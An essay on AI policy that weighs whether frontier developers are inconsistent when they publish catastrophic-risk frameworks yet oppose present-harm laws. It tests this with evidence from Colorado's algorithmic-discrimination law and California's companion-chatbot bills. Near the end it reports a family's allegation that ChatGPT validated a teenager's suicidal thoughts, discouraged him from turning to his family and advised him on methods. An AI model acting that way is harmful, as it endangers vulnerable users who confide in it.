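# Whether AI developers are inconsistent when they oppose laws on present harms and adopt catastrophic-risk frameworks

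## The charge of inconsistency and how it could be tested

Since 2023, many of the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have published plans to keep those models from causing a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack on essential services. Several of these companies, or trade groups they belong to, have also opposed laws and lawsuits about harms that AI already causes. The disputes concern discrimination by automated hiring systems, the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, fake intimate images, and the copying of books and pictures to train models. Critics call this inconsistent. The companies answer that they objected to particular rules, not to being held accountable.

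Statutes usually define frontier developers by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. In a catastrophic-risk framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. A present-harm law is a law or legal claim about injuries that AI already causes.

### Frameworks and present-harm laws

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of skill at which a model would pose a severe risk. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. All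 twelve provide for safeguards on released models, and eleven provide for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such promises as "if-then commitments", in which the developer applies the safeguard if tests reveal the capability.

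The frameworks cover a narrow range of harms. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common threats in METR's comparison. Only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination, and no developer lists self-harm or copyright. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explicitly reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and research.

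Frameworks are also easy to change. Anthropic describes its own as voluntary, and the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped an earlier promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, though it did not weaken any protection it already had. A California law, SB 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer still writes its own thresholds.

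Present-harm laws are more varied. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts AI policies by the harm they address, starting with misinformation and biased automated decisions. Kak and Myers-West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, have compiled a list of state laws. When they wrote, two-thirds of American states had laws against deepfake pornography and half had laws against deceptive AI-generated election material. At least eleven had introduced bills on health insurers that use AI to deny claims. Tennessee and California protected artists against unauthorised use of their likeness. Other bills would have required companies to tell people when an algorithm had affected a decision about their job, housing, healthcare or education. Older law that doesn't mention AI can also apply, such as negligence, product liability, civil-rights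 statutes and copyright.

How much such a law costs a developer depends heavily on what it requires and who can enforce it. A duty of care obliges a company to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others, and a court can later decide that those steps were inadequate. A private right of action lets injured people sue under a law that otherwise only officials could enforce. A statute with both may expose a company to thousands of claims, while a disclosure statute on the same subject, enforced by one attorney general, may require only a paragraph on its website. Federal law can remove both the duty and the right to sue by overriding state law, which is called preemption.

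### What each side says

The developers' answer, the merits defence, is that they opposed rules because the rules were badly drafted, would create fifty different state regimes, or rested on untested legal theories. OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" that "could slow innovation without improving safety" when it announced a letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) expresses the general sentiment that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well".

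Critics say developers are selective about responsibility, accepting duties that demand little of them and resisting those that expose them to real liability. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 blog post in which David Thorstad argued that technology companies talk about existential risk to look safety-minded and so deflect attention from the harms they cause now. Kak and Myers-West deny that the complaint about a patchwork of state laws has any basis in fact. They write that state legislatures passed targeted rules that had already been "whittled down to the bare minimum by armies of Big Tech lobbyists", and that the surviving rules were "the ceiling of what we should be looking for, not the floor".

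The two camps often argue past each other because they are answering different questions: whether a company's positions contradict each other, whether its stated reasons are sincere, and whether its objections are sound. A company that backs tests for bioweapons and opposes a discrimination statute contradicts itself only if it also holds a principle that covers both, such as that developers should answer in court for any harm they could foresee. Consistent positions do not prove sincerity, since a company may hold them to save money. An objection can be sound even if it is insincere. For example, a statute's definition of an AI system is defective if it covers every spreadsheet, even if the company pointing this out would have opposed any definition.

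### The argument that existing law suffices

Developers have a good reply to the charge of contradiction. They argue that tort, civil-rights and copyright law already cover the harms AI causes today, while nothing covered catastrophes, so it makes sense to want new rules only for catastrophes. Google's 2026 paper is the clearest company statement of this argument. It proposes a new regulatory organisation for frontier models, funded by industry and overseen by a federal agency. For everyday applications, it proposes applying existing law and sometimes amending it. The argument rests on a maxim in an earlier Google document, *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*: "If something is illegal without AI, then it's illegal with AI." In a 2026 *Scaling Laws* interview with the podcast host Kevin Frazier, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described children's safety, information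 integrity and the future of work as fairly traditional questions, "old wine in new bottles".

People outside the companies have made a similar distinction. In a law review article, Kolt (2024) observed that proposals such as the EU's AI Act mainly targeted immediate risks and left a gap in addressing larger, longer-term ones. *What does safe responsible AI really mean*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes a paper that treats the dispute over present harms and future risks as an organisational problem and argues that existing agencies, with suitable training, should handle most near-term harms.

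Both halves of the argument are somewhat overstated. Criminal law already forbade making biological weapons, and the victim of an AI-assisted attack could in principle have sued the developer. But developers had no duty to look for the danger before release, which matters because damages are a poor remedy for an event that kills more people than the developer could compensate. As for present harms, a law may cover an injury in principle even though the injured person cannot use it in practice. Google concedes in its paper that AI raises new questions about how to determine intent and assign responsibility. A rejected job applicant who never learns that software screened her out will not bring a civil-rights claim. The disclosure bills on Kak and Myers-West's list would fill that gap. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on Google's AI Principles* similarly argues that legislators should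 be able to ban deepfakes promptly, without first looking for a way to stretch libel law to cover them.

Google accepts that there are gaps. Its 2024 principles call for filling them, and in its 2026 paper it asks Congress to require watermarks on AI-generated content and to set rules for how chatbots treat minors. The disagreement is over where the gaps are and who decides, a point Gondwe (2026) raises in the title of *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*.

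A developer that uses this argument also commits itself to accepting liability under the existing law it points to. It may still deny that it was negligent, or plead fair use, the copyright doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, as Google does for training on public data, because that defence is part of existing law. But it abandons the argument if it tells a judge that existing law does not cover AI because, say, a chatbot is not a product or nobody owes a duty of care for what they write. It also abandons the argument if it asks Congress to override the state tort and civil-rights law that was supposed to make new statutes unnecessary. The argument also depends on agencies being willing to enforce existing law. According to The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI 'going surprisingly well'* (2023), the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department's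 Civil Rights Division and two other federal bodies had vowed to apply existing law to AI. If agencies stop doing so, the developer's case for relying on them weakens.

### Distraction, and a third reading

Critics often add the broader claim that talk of existential risk itself draws attention away from present harms. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of this Distraction Argument, such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while calling for self-regulation, lets corporations frame discussion around the future, and turns legislators towards hypothetical systems. The argument concludes that these effects distract from real harms. Swoboda and colleagues examine whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2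 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation. Legislators also continued to address present harms, and Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", but concede some trade-offs, such as whether to spend effort cleaning biased training data. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. A more serious limitation is that evidence of continued attention from politicians does not show what companies were doing to the resulting bills.

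Experiments on the public support the same conclusion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online studies with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential threats from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential items raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the studies, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In one study, people who read them rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction, and the next study did not reproduce it. *Anthropomorphism in the age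 of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that these results about news readers don't establish what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention, which are what lobbying tries to influence.

The critics' case against developers does not depend on the Distraction Argument, since a company can fight a discrimination bill whether or not anyone is distracted. Swoboda and colleagues offer a different explanation of such conduct, which is that companies in for-profit markets commonly resist regulation and recommend self-regulation. They add that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks.

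This suggests a third reading, cost avoidance, on which developers resist any costly binding duty, whatever the harm. On this reading, they publish frameworks because frameworks are cheap, and they would fight an expensive catastrophic-risk law as hard as an expensive discrimination law. This could be true without anyone lying. Frontier developers depend on investors who have put up enormous sums, and a company that accepts an expensive constraint alone may lose ground to its rivals. Google's proposal for frontier models can be read this way, since it puts industry representatives on the regulator's board and keeps audit reports confidential, and Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary. Frazier asked Walker whether this was another attempt by big technology companies to build a "regulatory moat". Under Google's proposal,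 however, developers could later have to submit models to substantive audits, which would be a real burden.

### Five tests

Statements of principle fit all three readings. What a developer does when circumstances change is more informative, and there are five changes worth watching.

The amendment test is whether a developer stops opposing a bill once legislators fix the defect it named but keep the duty the bill imposes. For example, a company that objected to a vague definition should drop its opposition once the definition is clear. If it raises a new objection after each amendment, the vague definition was probably not its real reason for opposing the bill.

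The substitute test is whether the developer proposes another binding rule that covers the same harm. Google's paper does this for children, proposing mandatory protocols for chatbot conversations about self-harm and a ban on gamified rewards, but it has no heading on discrimination. A developer that thinks existing law is sufficient need not propose anything new, but then the evidence has to come from its conduct under existing law.

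The parity test checks whether a developer that objects to a law on present harms raises the same objection to a catastrophic-risk law with the same feature. OpenAI does so with its complaint about a patchwork of laws. In 2024 it used that complaint against SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom vetoed, and the letter that OpenAI (2025) sent the governor a year later concerned duplicate rules on frontier model safety. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* returns to the theme in 2026. This is evidence against selectivity, but it does not help to decide whether OpenAI has an honest dislike of fragmented law or dislikes costly law in general.

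Complaints about a patchwork of laws can also be put to a forum test, which is whether they disappear where one legislature or regulator governs the whole market. The channel test is whether trade groups' positions, campaign money and court filings are consistent with the developer's public statements.

| Test | Merits defence predicts | Selective-responsibility charge predicts | Cost-avoidance reading predicts |
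|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Opposition ends once the defect is gone | Opposition to present-harm laws continues on new grounds | Opposition continues, for any harm, while the duty stays costly |
| Substitute | A binding alternative of similar weight, or acceptance of liability under existing law | Binding proposals for catastrophes, voluntary ones for present harms | Voluntary or cheap proposals for both |
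| Parity | Same objection to both kinds of law | Objection reserved for present-harm laws | Same objection wherever the law is costly |
| Forum | The patchwork complaint disappears and the developer accepts the rule | Another objection replaces it for present harms | Another objection replaces it for any costly rule |
| Channel | Public and private positions agree | A harder line in private on present harms only | A harder line in private on both |

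All of this bears on whether a company was sincere, but judging whether its objection was sound requires reading the statute. None of the tests works on a law that costs little to comply with, because a company trying to avoid costs has no reason to oppose it. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a California bill on children and companion chatbots, and said the bill built on measures the company had long advanced through its own products. A company spends little to comply with a duty it already largely meets, so the letter alone is compatible with all three readings.

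### How far one amendment should move a reader

Suppose a state bill would require developers of hiring software to take reasonable care against discrimination and would let rejected applicants sue. A company opposes it, saying the bill's definition of a covered decision is too vague to follow. The legislature rewrites only the definition, and the company drops its opposition.

A reader starts at even odds between the merits defence and the view that the company was avoiding the cost. (For the moment it makes no difference whether it avoids costs everywhere or only for present harms.) Say that a company with an honest objection would withdraw in 70% of such cases, since it might have other honest objections, and that a cost-avoiding company would withdraw in 20%, perhaps because it expects to lose anyway. Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of these two figures:

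1 × (0.70 / 0.20) = 3.5

Odds of 3.5 to 1 give the merits defence a probability of about 78%. If the company had kept up its opposition, the ratio would have been 0.30 to 0.80, and the probability would have fallen to about 27%.

Now suppose the amendment also deleted the applicants' right to sue, leaving enforcement to an attorney general with a small staff. The honest company still withdraws in 70% of cases. The cost-avoiding company has little left to oppose, so it withdraws in, say, 65%. The ratio is 1.08, and the reader's estimate rises from 50% to 52%. The same withdrawal is now almost worthless as evidence, because both kinds of company are about equally likely to withdraw.

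The cost of complying with a real amendment is usually harder to estimate than in this example. A reader who thought the new text equally likely to be costly or cheap would average the two figures for the cost-avoiding company, get 42.5%, and end at 62% rather than 78%. Even the 78% result doesn't help the reader choose between the two critical readings, selective responsibility and cost avoidance. Both predict the same behaviour here, so if they were equally likely at the start, they still split the remaining 22% evenly, and the parity test is needed to distinguish them.

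### Borrowing from research on climate lobbying

The channel test has a working model in climate policy. InfluenceMap, a nonprofit think tank, scores what companies do about climate legislation. Its *LobbyMap Methodology* gives each company two marks from 0 to 100, one for its own lobbying and one for that of its trade associations. The second is weighted by the strength of the company's ties, so a seat on an association's board counts for more than ordinary membership. Another score measures how hard the company lobbies, regardless of the side it takes. Applied to AI, this score could identify a developer that endorses a catastrophic-risk law in one blog post but sends lobbyists to every hearing on a chatbot bill.

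InfluenceMap draws its evidence from company websites, social media, executives' statements, financial filings, press reports and comments to regulators, some of which it obtains through freedom-of-information requests. Its *Comments and Questions* says the scoring uses evidence up to five years old and gives the newest most weight. InfluenceMap does not rely on what companies volunteer, which its own findings suggest is often incomplete. Its *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* found that nearly three-quarters of the world's largest companies report something about their direct climate lobbying, but only 15% do so completely and accurately, and nearly 90% disclose little or nothing meaningful about lobbying through trade associations and other intermediaries. Transparency International's *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?* used InfluenceMap's data on companies attending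 UN climate conferences and found a significant discrepancy between their rhetoric and their stance on policies.

InfluenceMap's *Methodology for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* acknowledges that it does not capture private meetings or undisclosed flows of money, which would be some of the most useful evidence. A version for AI would also need to include court filings, which are not on InfluenceMap's list of sources. These filings matter a great deal when a company argues that existing law is sufficient.

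The harder problem in applying this method to AI is choosing a standard to score developers against. InfluenceMap scores companies against the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and governments' proposals for meeting the Paris Agreement, so it does not have to decide for itself what a good climate law is. AI policy has no such agreed standard, and counting every opposed bill as obstruction would assume that every bill was good. Scoring each developer against its own announced principles avoids that assumption, but favours companies that announce very little.

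## Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems, SB 24-205. The legislature postponed it once and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, before it had taken effect. Legislators rewrote some of the clauses that opponents had criticised and deleted others, so the case is well suited to the amendment test.

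### What the 2024 act required

The act applied to any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a person, such as whether she got a job, a loan, a home, an insurance policy or a university place. Developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, both had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours an individual or group.

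The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official summary of the act, lists steps that gave a company a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A developer had to give deployers the information needed to assess the system, publish a summary of its high-risk systems, and warn the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment, review each system every year, and let people correct their data and appeal to a human where technically feasible. It also had to tell the attorney general about any discrimination it discovered.

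Before using software to rank job applicants, for example, an employer would have had to write down what the software was for, what data it processed, how it might discriminate and how the employer would monitor it. If the annual review showed that the software was discriminating against women, the employer would have had 90 days to report this. The software's vendor would have had the presumption in its favour if it had supplied the right documents, but the attorney general could have rebutted it, for instance with evidence that the vendor knew of the flaw and did nothing.

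The act imposed a duty of care on developers, but only the attorney general could enforce it, so private parties could not sue under it. The maximum penalty was $20,000 per violation. If a court had counted each of 500 rejected applicants as a separate violation, the employer would have faced penalties of up to $10 million.

### Which objections had force

Much of the early criticism was general. Objections to particular clauses came mainly from Governor Jared Polis, who signed the bill reluctantly, and from xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot and sued the state in April 2026.

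Polis's main legal objection, in a signing letter quoted by The Colorado Sun, was that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent". This objection is more about policy than drafting, and it overstates how unusual the act was. Federal employment law has treated some hiring practices as unlawful because of their effects since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. An intent requirement would also exempt most biased software, since few developers set out to discriminate. Still, legislators who agreed with Polis could have added one and kept the rest of the act. Texas did something similar when it softened its own AI law to require both intent and an adverse outcome, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

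A stronger objection concerned an exception in the definition of discrimination, for certain uses meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Colorado was permitting discrimination it approved of, contrary to the Equal Protection Clause, and forcing developers to adopt the state's viewpoint, contrary to the First Amendment. No court has ruled on this, but courts review government preferences based on race very strictly, so the exception was a legal weakness. The legislature could have deleted it with a one-line amendment and left the duty of care unchanged.

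The act's scope was the most serious practical problem for developers of general-purpose models. It covered any content an AI system produced about a consumer if someone used that content as a basis for a consequential decision. A manager who asked a chatbot for a summary of a CV might have turned the chatbot into a high-risk system and given its developer a duty of care over a use the developer had not designed or advertised it for. Limiting the duty to foreseeable risks would have helped, but developers of general-purpose models can foresee many uses.

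This objection is less persuasive for some of xAI's own products, because the company could foresee their use in high-stakes decisions. Its consumer terms forbid high-stakes automated decisions about matters such as credit, jobs and housing, but its enterprise terms don't expressly ban them. xAI told the court that it was quickly gaining customers who would use Grok to help make decisions about lending, insurance and housing.

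The free-speech claim is weaker. State Representative Brianna Titone, one of the act's sponsors, told The Colorado Sun that the law was "about consequential decisions, not about freedom of speech". Much of xAI's evidence supports her point, because it concerns how rival chatbots draw popes, discuss gun control and advise a driver whose petrol station is 100 feet away, and none of these is a consequential decision such as hiring. xAI could reply that the same model ranks CVs and answers political questions, so retraining it for one purpose may affect the other. That is possible, but it is a reason to narrow the duty to products sold for consequential decisions.

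xAI also objects that the act applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, although the company is based in California and has no Colorado office. It invokes the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade. States routinely protect their residents from out-of-state sellers, however, and xAI has customers in Colorado. The Supreme Court also narrowed this kind of challenge in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from other states. The company's complaint of vagueness has more to it, since the act left "historical discrimination" undefined, but the attorney general had the power to clarify such terms by rule.

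### Who was objecting

Some of the sharpest criticism of the act came from Colorado's own leaders. Weeks after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said they intended to revise it and warned of a patchwork of state rules. In May 2025, Polis and Weiser joined a US senator, two members of Congress and Denver's mayor in asking to delay the act until January 2027. That August, Weiser, who would have enforced the act, called it "really problematic".

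These officials' criticism is better evidence of a real problem than a company's would be, because none of them stood to pay a penalty. But they feared that the act would drive businesses out of the state, so they were not neutral. xAI quoted their remarks approvingly in its complaint, according to News From The States' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. The officials had asked for a revision, whereas xAI was asking the court to block the law.

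Opposition came from many businesses besides AI developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned in 2024 that the act would hold back innovation. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, called it "not a smart play". Many of the businesses that chambers of commerce represent, such as employers and lenders, would have been deployers and had their own costs to avoid.

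xAI is the only frontier developer that challenged Colorado's law in court. It has published a catastrophic-risk framework and has also sued California over a law on training-data disclosure. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no witnesses for frontier developers at the Senate committee hearing on the replacement bill. Other developers may still have been involved through private meetings or trade associations, which a witness list would not show. The Colorado dispute therefore supports conclusions about xAI and business associations, but few about OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

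### How the replacement came about

Polis called a special session in August 2025, partly to fix the act before it took effect in February 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, industry had criticized the act before amendments stalled in the regular session, and similar criticism stalled each of the new bills in the special session. Days before the special session closed, Rodriguez proposed moving the effective date to 30 June 2026, and the legislature settled for that delay.

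Industry criticism therefore helped stop amendments to a law that industry wanted amended. This would be strong evidence against the merits defence if the failed bills had fixed the named defects and kept the duty of care. But a bill meant to fix one problem can create another, and opponents may have had sound reasons to reject these bills.

Polis then convened a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies. On 17 March 2026 the group released a draft that dropped the impact assessments, the annual reviews and the reports to the attorney general. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the draft would hold a developer liable for discriminatory results when a customer used its tool as designed, and the customer liable when the customer did not.

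xAI sued on 9 April, about three weeks after the draft appeared. On 24 April the US Justice Department joined the suit, in line with a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes its claim that the act compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion. Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on 27 April without ruling on whether the act was constitutional.

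Legislators introduced SB 26-189 at the start of May, and a Senate committee approved it 5–0 four days later. The session was due to end on 13 May, and Polis signed the bill that month. xAI's lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but it cannot be why they removed the duty of care, because the working group had dropped the provisions supporting that duty before xAI sued.

### What changed between the two laws

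The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a company to tell people before it uses automated technology to influence a consequential decision, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. That person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell their customers what the technology is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it is known to fail.

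| Feature of the 2024 act | What SB 26-189 does | Cure or removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Covers any AI content used as a basis for a decision | Covers output only if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Cures a named defect |
| Exception for diversity measures | Drops it, with the whole definition of algorithmic discrimination | Cures the defect and removes the duty |
| Reasonable care against discriminatory results, whatever the intent | Relies on existing anti-discrimination law | Removes the duty |
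| Developer answers for foreseeable risks of customers' uses | Developer answers only for intended or marketed uses, in proportion to its fault | Cures a named defect |
| Impact assessments, annual reviews and risk-management programmes | Drops them | Removes the duty |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Drops them | Removes the duty |
| Notice, correction and human review | Keeps them in narrower form | Mostly keeps the duty |
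| Reaches out-of-state developers doing business in Colorado | Still reaches them | Leaves the objection unanswered |
| Attorney general alone enforces, up to $20,000 per violation | Keeps both, and adds a 60-day chance to correct most violations until 2030 | Softens enforcement |

The new scope clause is one change that does fix a problem with the law. It exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. Legislators could have added this clause to the old duty of care, but they removed the duty, along with the assessments and reviews through which a company would have discovered discrimination.

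SB 26-189 is tougher than the 2024 act in a few respects. It covers conventional scoring software as well as AI. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that it applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, and it voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

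This is close to what a developer should want if it believes that existing law already covers present harms. The older law supplies the liability, and the new notices tell a rejected applicant that software was involved. But she may still be unable to prove discrimination, because nobody has to find out whether the software ranks women lower in general. Enforcement will also be limited. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the new work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

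### The money and the compromise

Rodriguez sponsored both laws and was openly disappointed with the second. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that he told the Senate committee the money people had spent on the issue could have built a new wing of the Capitol. He described the new bill as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". His account is credible as a description of the pressure legislators felt, but it gives no total or breakdown by company, so it cannot show how much frontier developers spent compared with banks, employers and other deployers. Rodriguez said the retreat was also due to the Trump administration going in a different direction on regulating AI.

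Members of the working group defended the result. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, an advocacy group, testified that all sides had made "tradeoffs and concessions" and warned legislators against upsetting the balance. Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, called the task monumental and said the right people in a room could solve a complex issue. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and a disability-rights coalition also supported the bill. Consumer Reports and Towards Justice wanted amendments.

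Support from consumer advocates shows that the new law contained more than industry's demands, but they may not have preferred it to the old one. By the time they testified, Weiser had agreed not to enforce the 2024 act, and the session had eight days left. The legislature did make one change against industry's interest. The working group's draft had allowed companies up to 90 days to correct a violation, which Rodriguez compared to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill cut this period to 60 days and set it to end in 2030.

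### What the amendment test shows

The Colorado Technology Association testified in support of SB 26-189, but that alone is weak evidence of why businesses had opposed the earlier law. A company with honest drafting objections would welcome the narrower scope, and a company trying to save money would welcome the end of impact assessments. The hypothetical amendment that also deleted the right to sue would not have separated these motives either. A useful test would have required a bill that had the narrower scope and no diversity exception but kept the duty of reasonable care, and Colorado never enacted one.

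The U.S. Chamber's later conduct is more informative. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) published draft rules for the new law on 11 August and an interim revision on 6 October, ahead of a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for that hearing, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed several revisions on the Chamber's behalf. But he asked for narrower duties throughout, and for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of companies' obligations.

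Some of these requests are reasonable. The interim rules presume that software influenced a decision if a reviewer looked at its output and reached a matching result. As Crenshaw points out, the presumption applies even if the reviewer reached that result independently, although the company can rebut it. Businesses also have a fair complaint if they receive the final rules only days before they must comply.

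Other requests would weaken what the legislature enacted. The Chamber wants companies to have to disclose only categories of data sources, but the statute lists "types, categories, and sources" separately, and the word "sources" would be redundant if categories were enough. The Chamber also describes the statute as requiring only review by a trained person with authority to overrule the software, but SB 26-189 also requires the reviewer to consider the relevant evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and not simply defer to it.

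The Chamber still objects even though the duty it first opposed is gone, which is some evidence that it wants to avoid costs. The evidence is not strong, because the Chamber is objecting to rules that did not exist in 2024 and some of its points are sound. It also doesn't show that businesses object more to present-harm laws than to catastrophic-risk laws. Other business groups also sought changes and more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

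### The objection that survived the replacement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, has continued to object to Colorado's approach. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, and wrote in the announcement that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. It argues that if a state law pressures a developer to distort accurate outputs without telling users, the developer may be deceiving them, and federal law would override the state law to the extent of the conflict.

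The FTC acknowledged that Colorado had replaced its act but found "many of the same concerns" in the new one. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, a law firm's summary, explains that the FTC objected to holding developers liable for discriminatory outcomes that their customers cause. Yet the clause it cites applies only when a customer uses the product as the developer intended and the result breaks existing anti-discrimination law. An objection to that clause is hard to distinguish from an objection to applying ordinary civil-rights law to AI developers at all. Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request* shares the FTC's concern about state laws and free speech, but urges the agency to show restraint with its own powers under Section 5.

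Unlike the FTC's position, xAI's next filing will be evidence of what developers want. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*, last updated on 16 November 2026, shows that the suit is pending, with no amended complaint and no motion against the new law. xAI did not have to file either by then, because the April order gives it 28 days to do so after Weiser adopts final rules.

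The order also protects companies from the replacement law. Weiser may not open an investigation or enforcement action over violations of either law that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's motion for an injunction. If he adopts the rules on 1 January 2027, xAI can wait until 29 January to file the motion, and the ruling could come months later.

xAI would have to rewrite much of its case, since the diversity exception and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination are both gone. Dropping the suit would fit the merits defence, but it would also fit cost avoidance, because the new law is cheaper to obey. If xAI instead attacked the clause on developers' liability, it would be much harder to believe that its quarrel had been with the drafting of the 2024 act.

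## California's chatbot laws and the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

xAI was the only frontier developer to fight Colorado's law in public, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in negotiating a California law on children's use of chatbots. Trade associations had opposed earlier versions, and families had sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play invented characters. The dispute makes it possible to compare what developers told the public, what their associations told legislators and what their lawyers told judges.

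Two teenagers' deaths prompted much of California's chatbot legislation. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and advised him on methods.

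### The two bills of 2025

In September 2025 the California legislature passed two bills on "companion chatbots", and Governor Newsom had a month to decide on them. Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, which the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored.

SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users in distress to a crisis line. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

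AB 1064 went much further than SB 243. It would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. A company could comply with SB 243 by taking precautions, but under AB 1064 good precautions might not have been enough. If a developer's safeguards failed in one of every million conversations with children, and children held ten million conversations a week, the developer should expect ten failures a week and could hardly call them unforeseeable. A court might have read the phrase less literally, but a company could not have known that before launching its product. AB 1064 would have let both the attorney general and harmed children sue.

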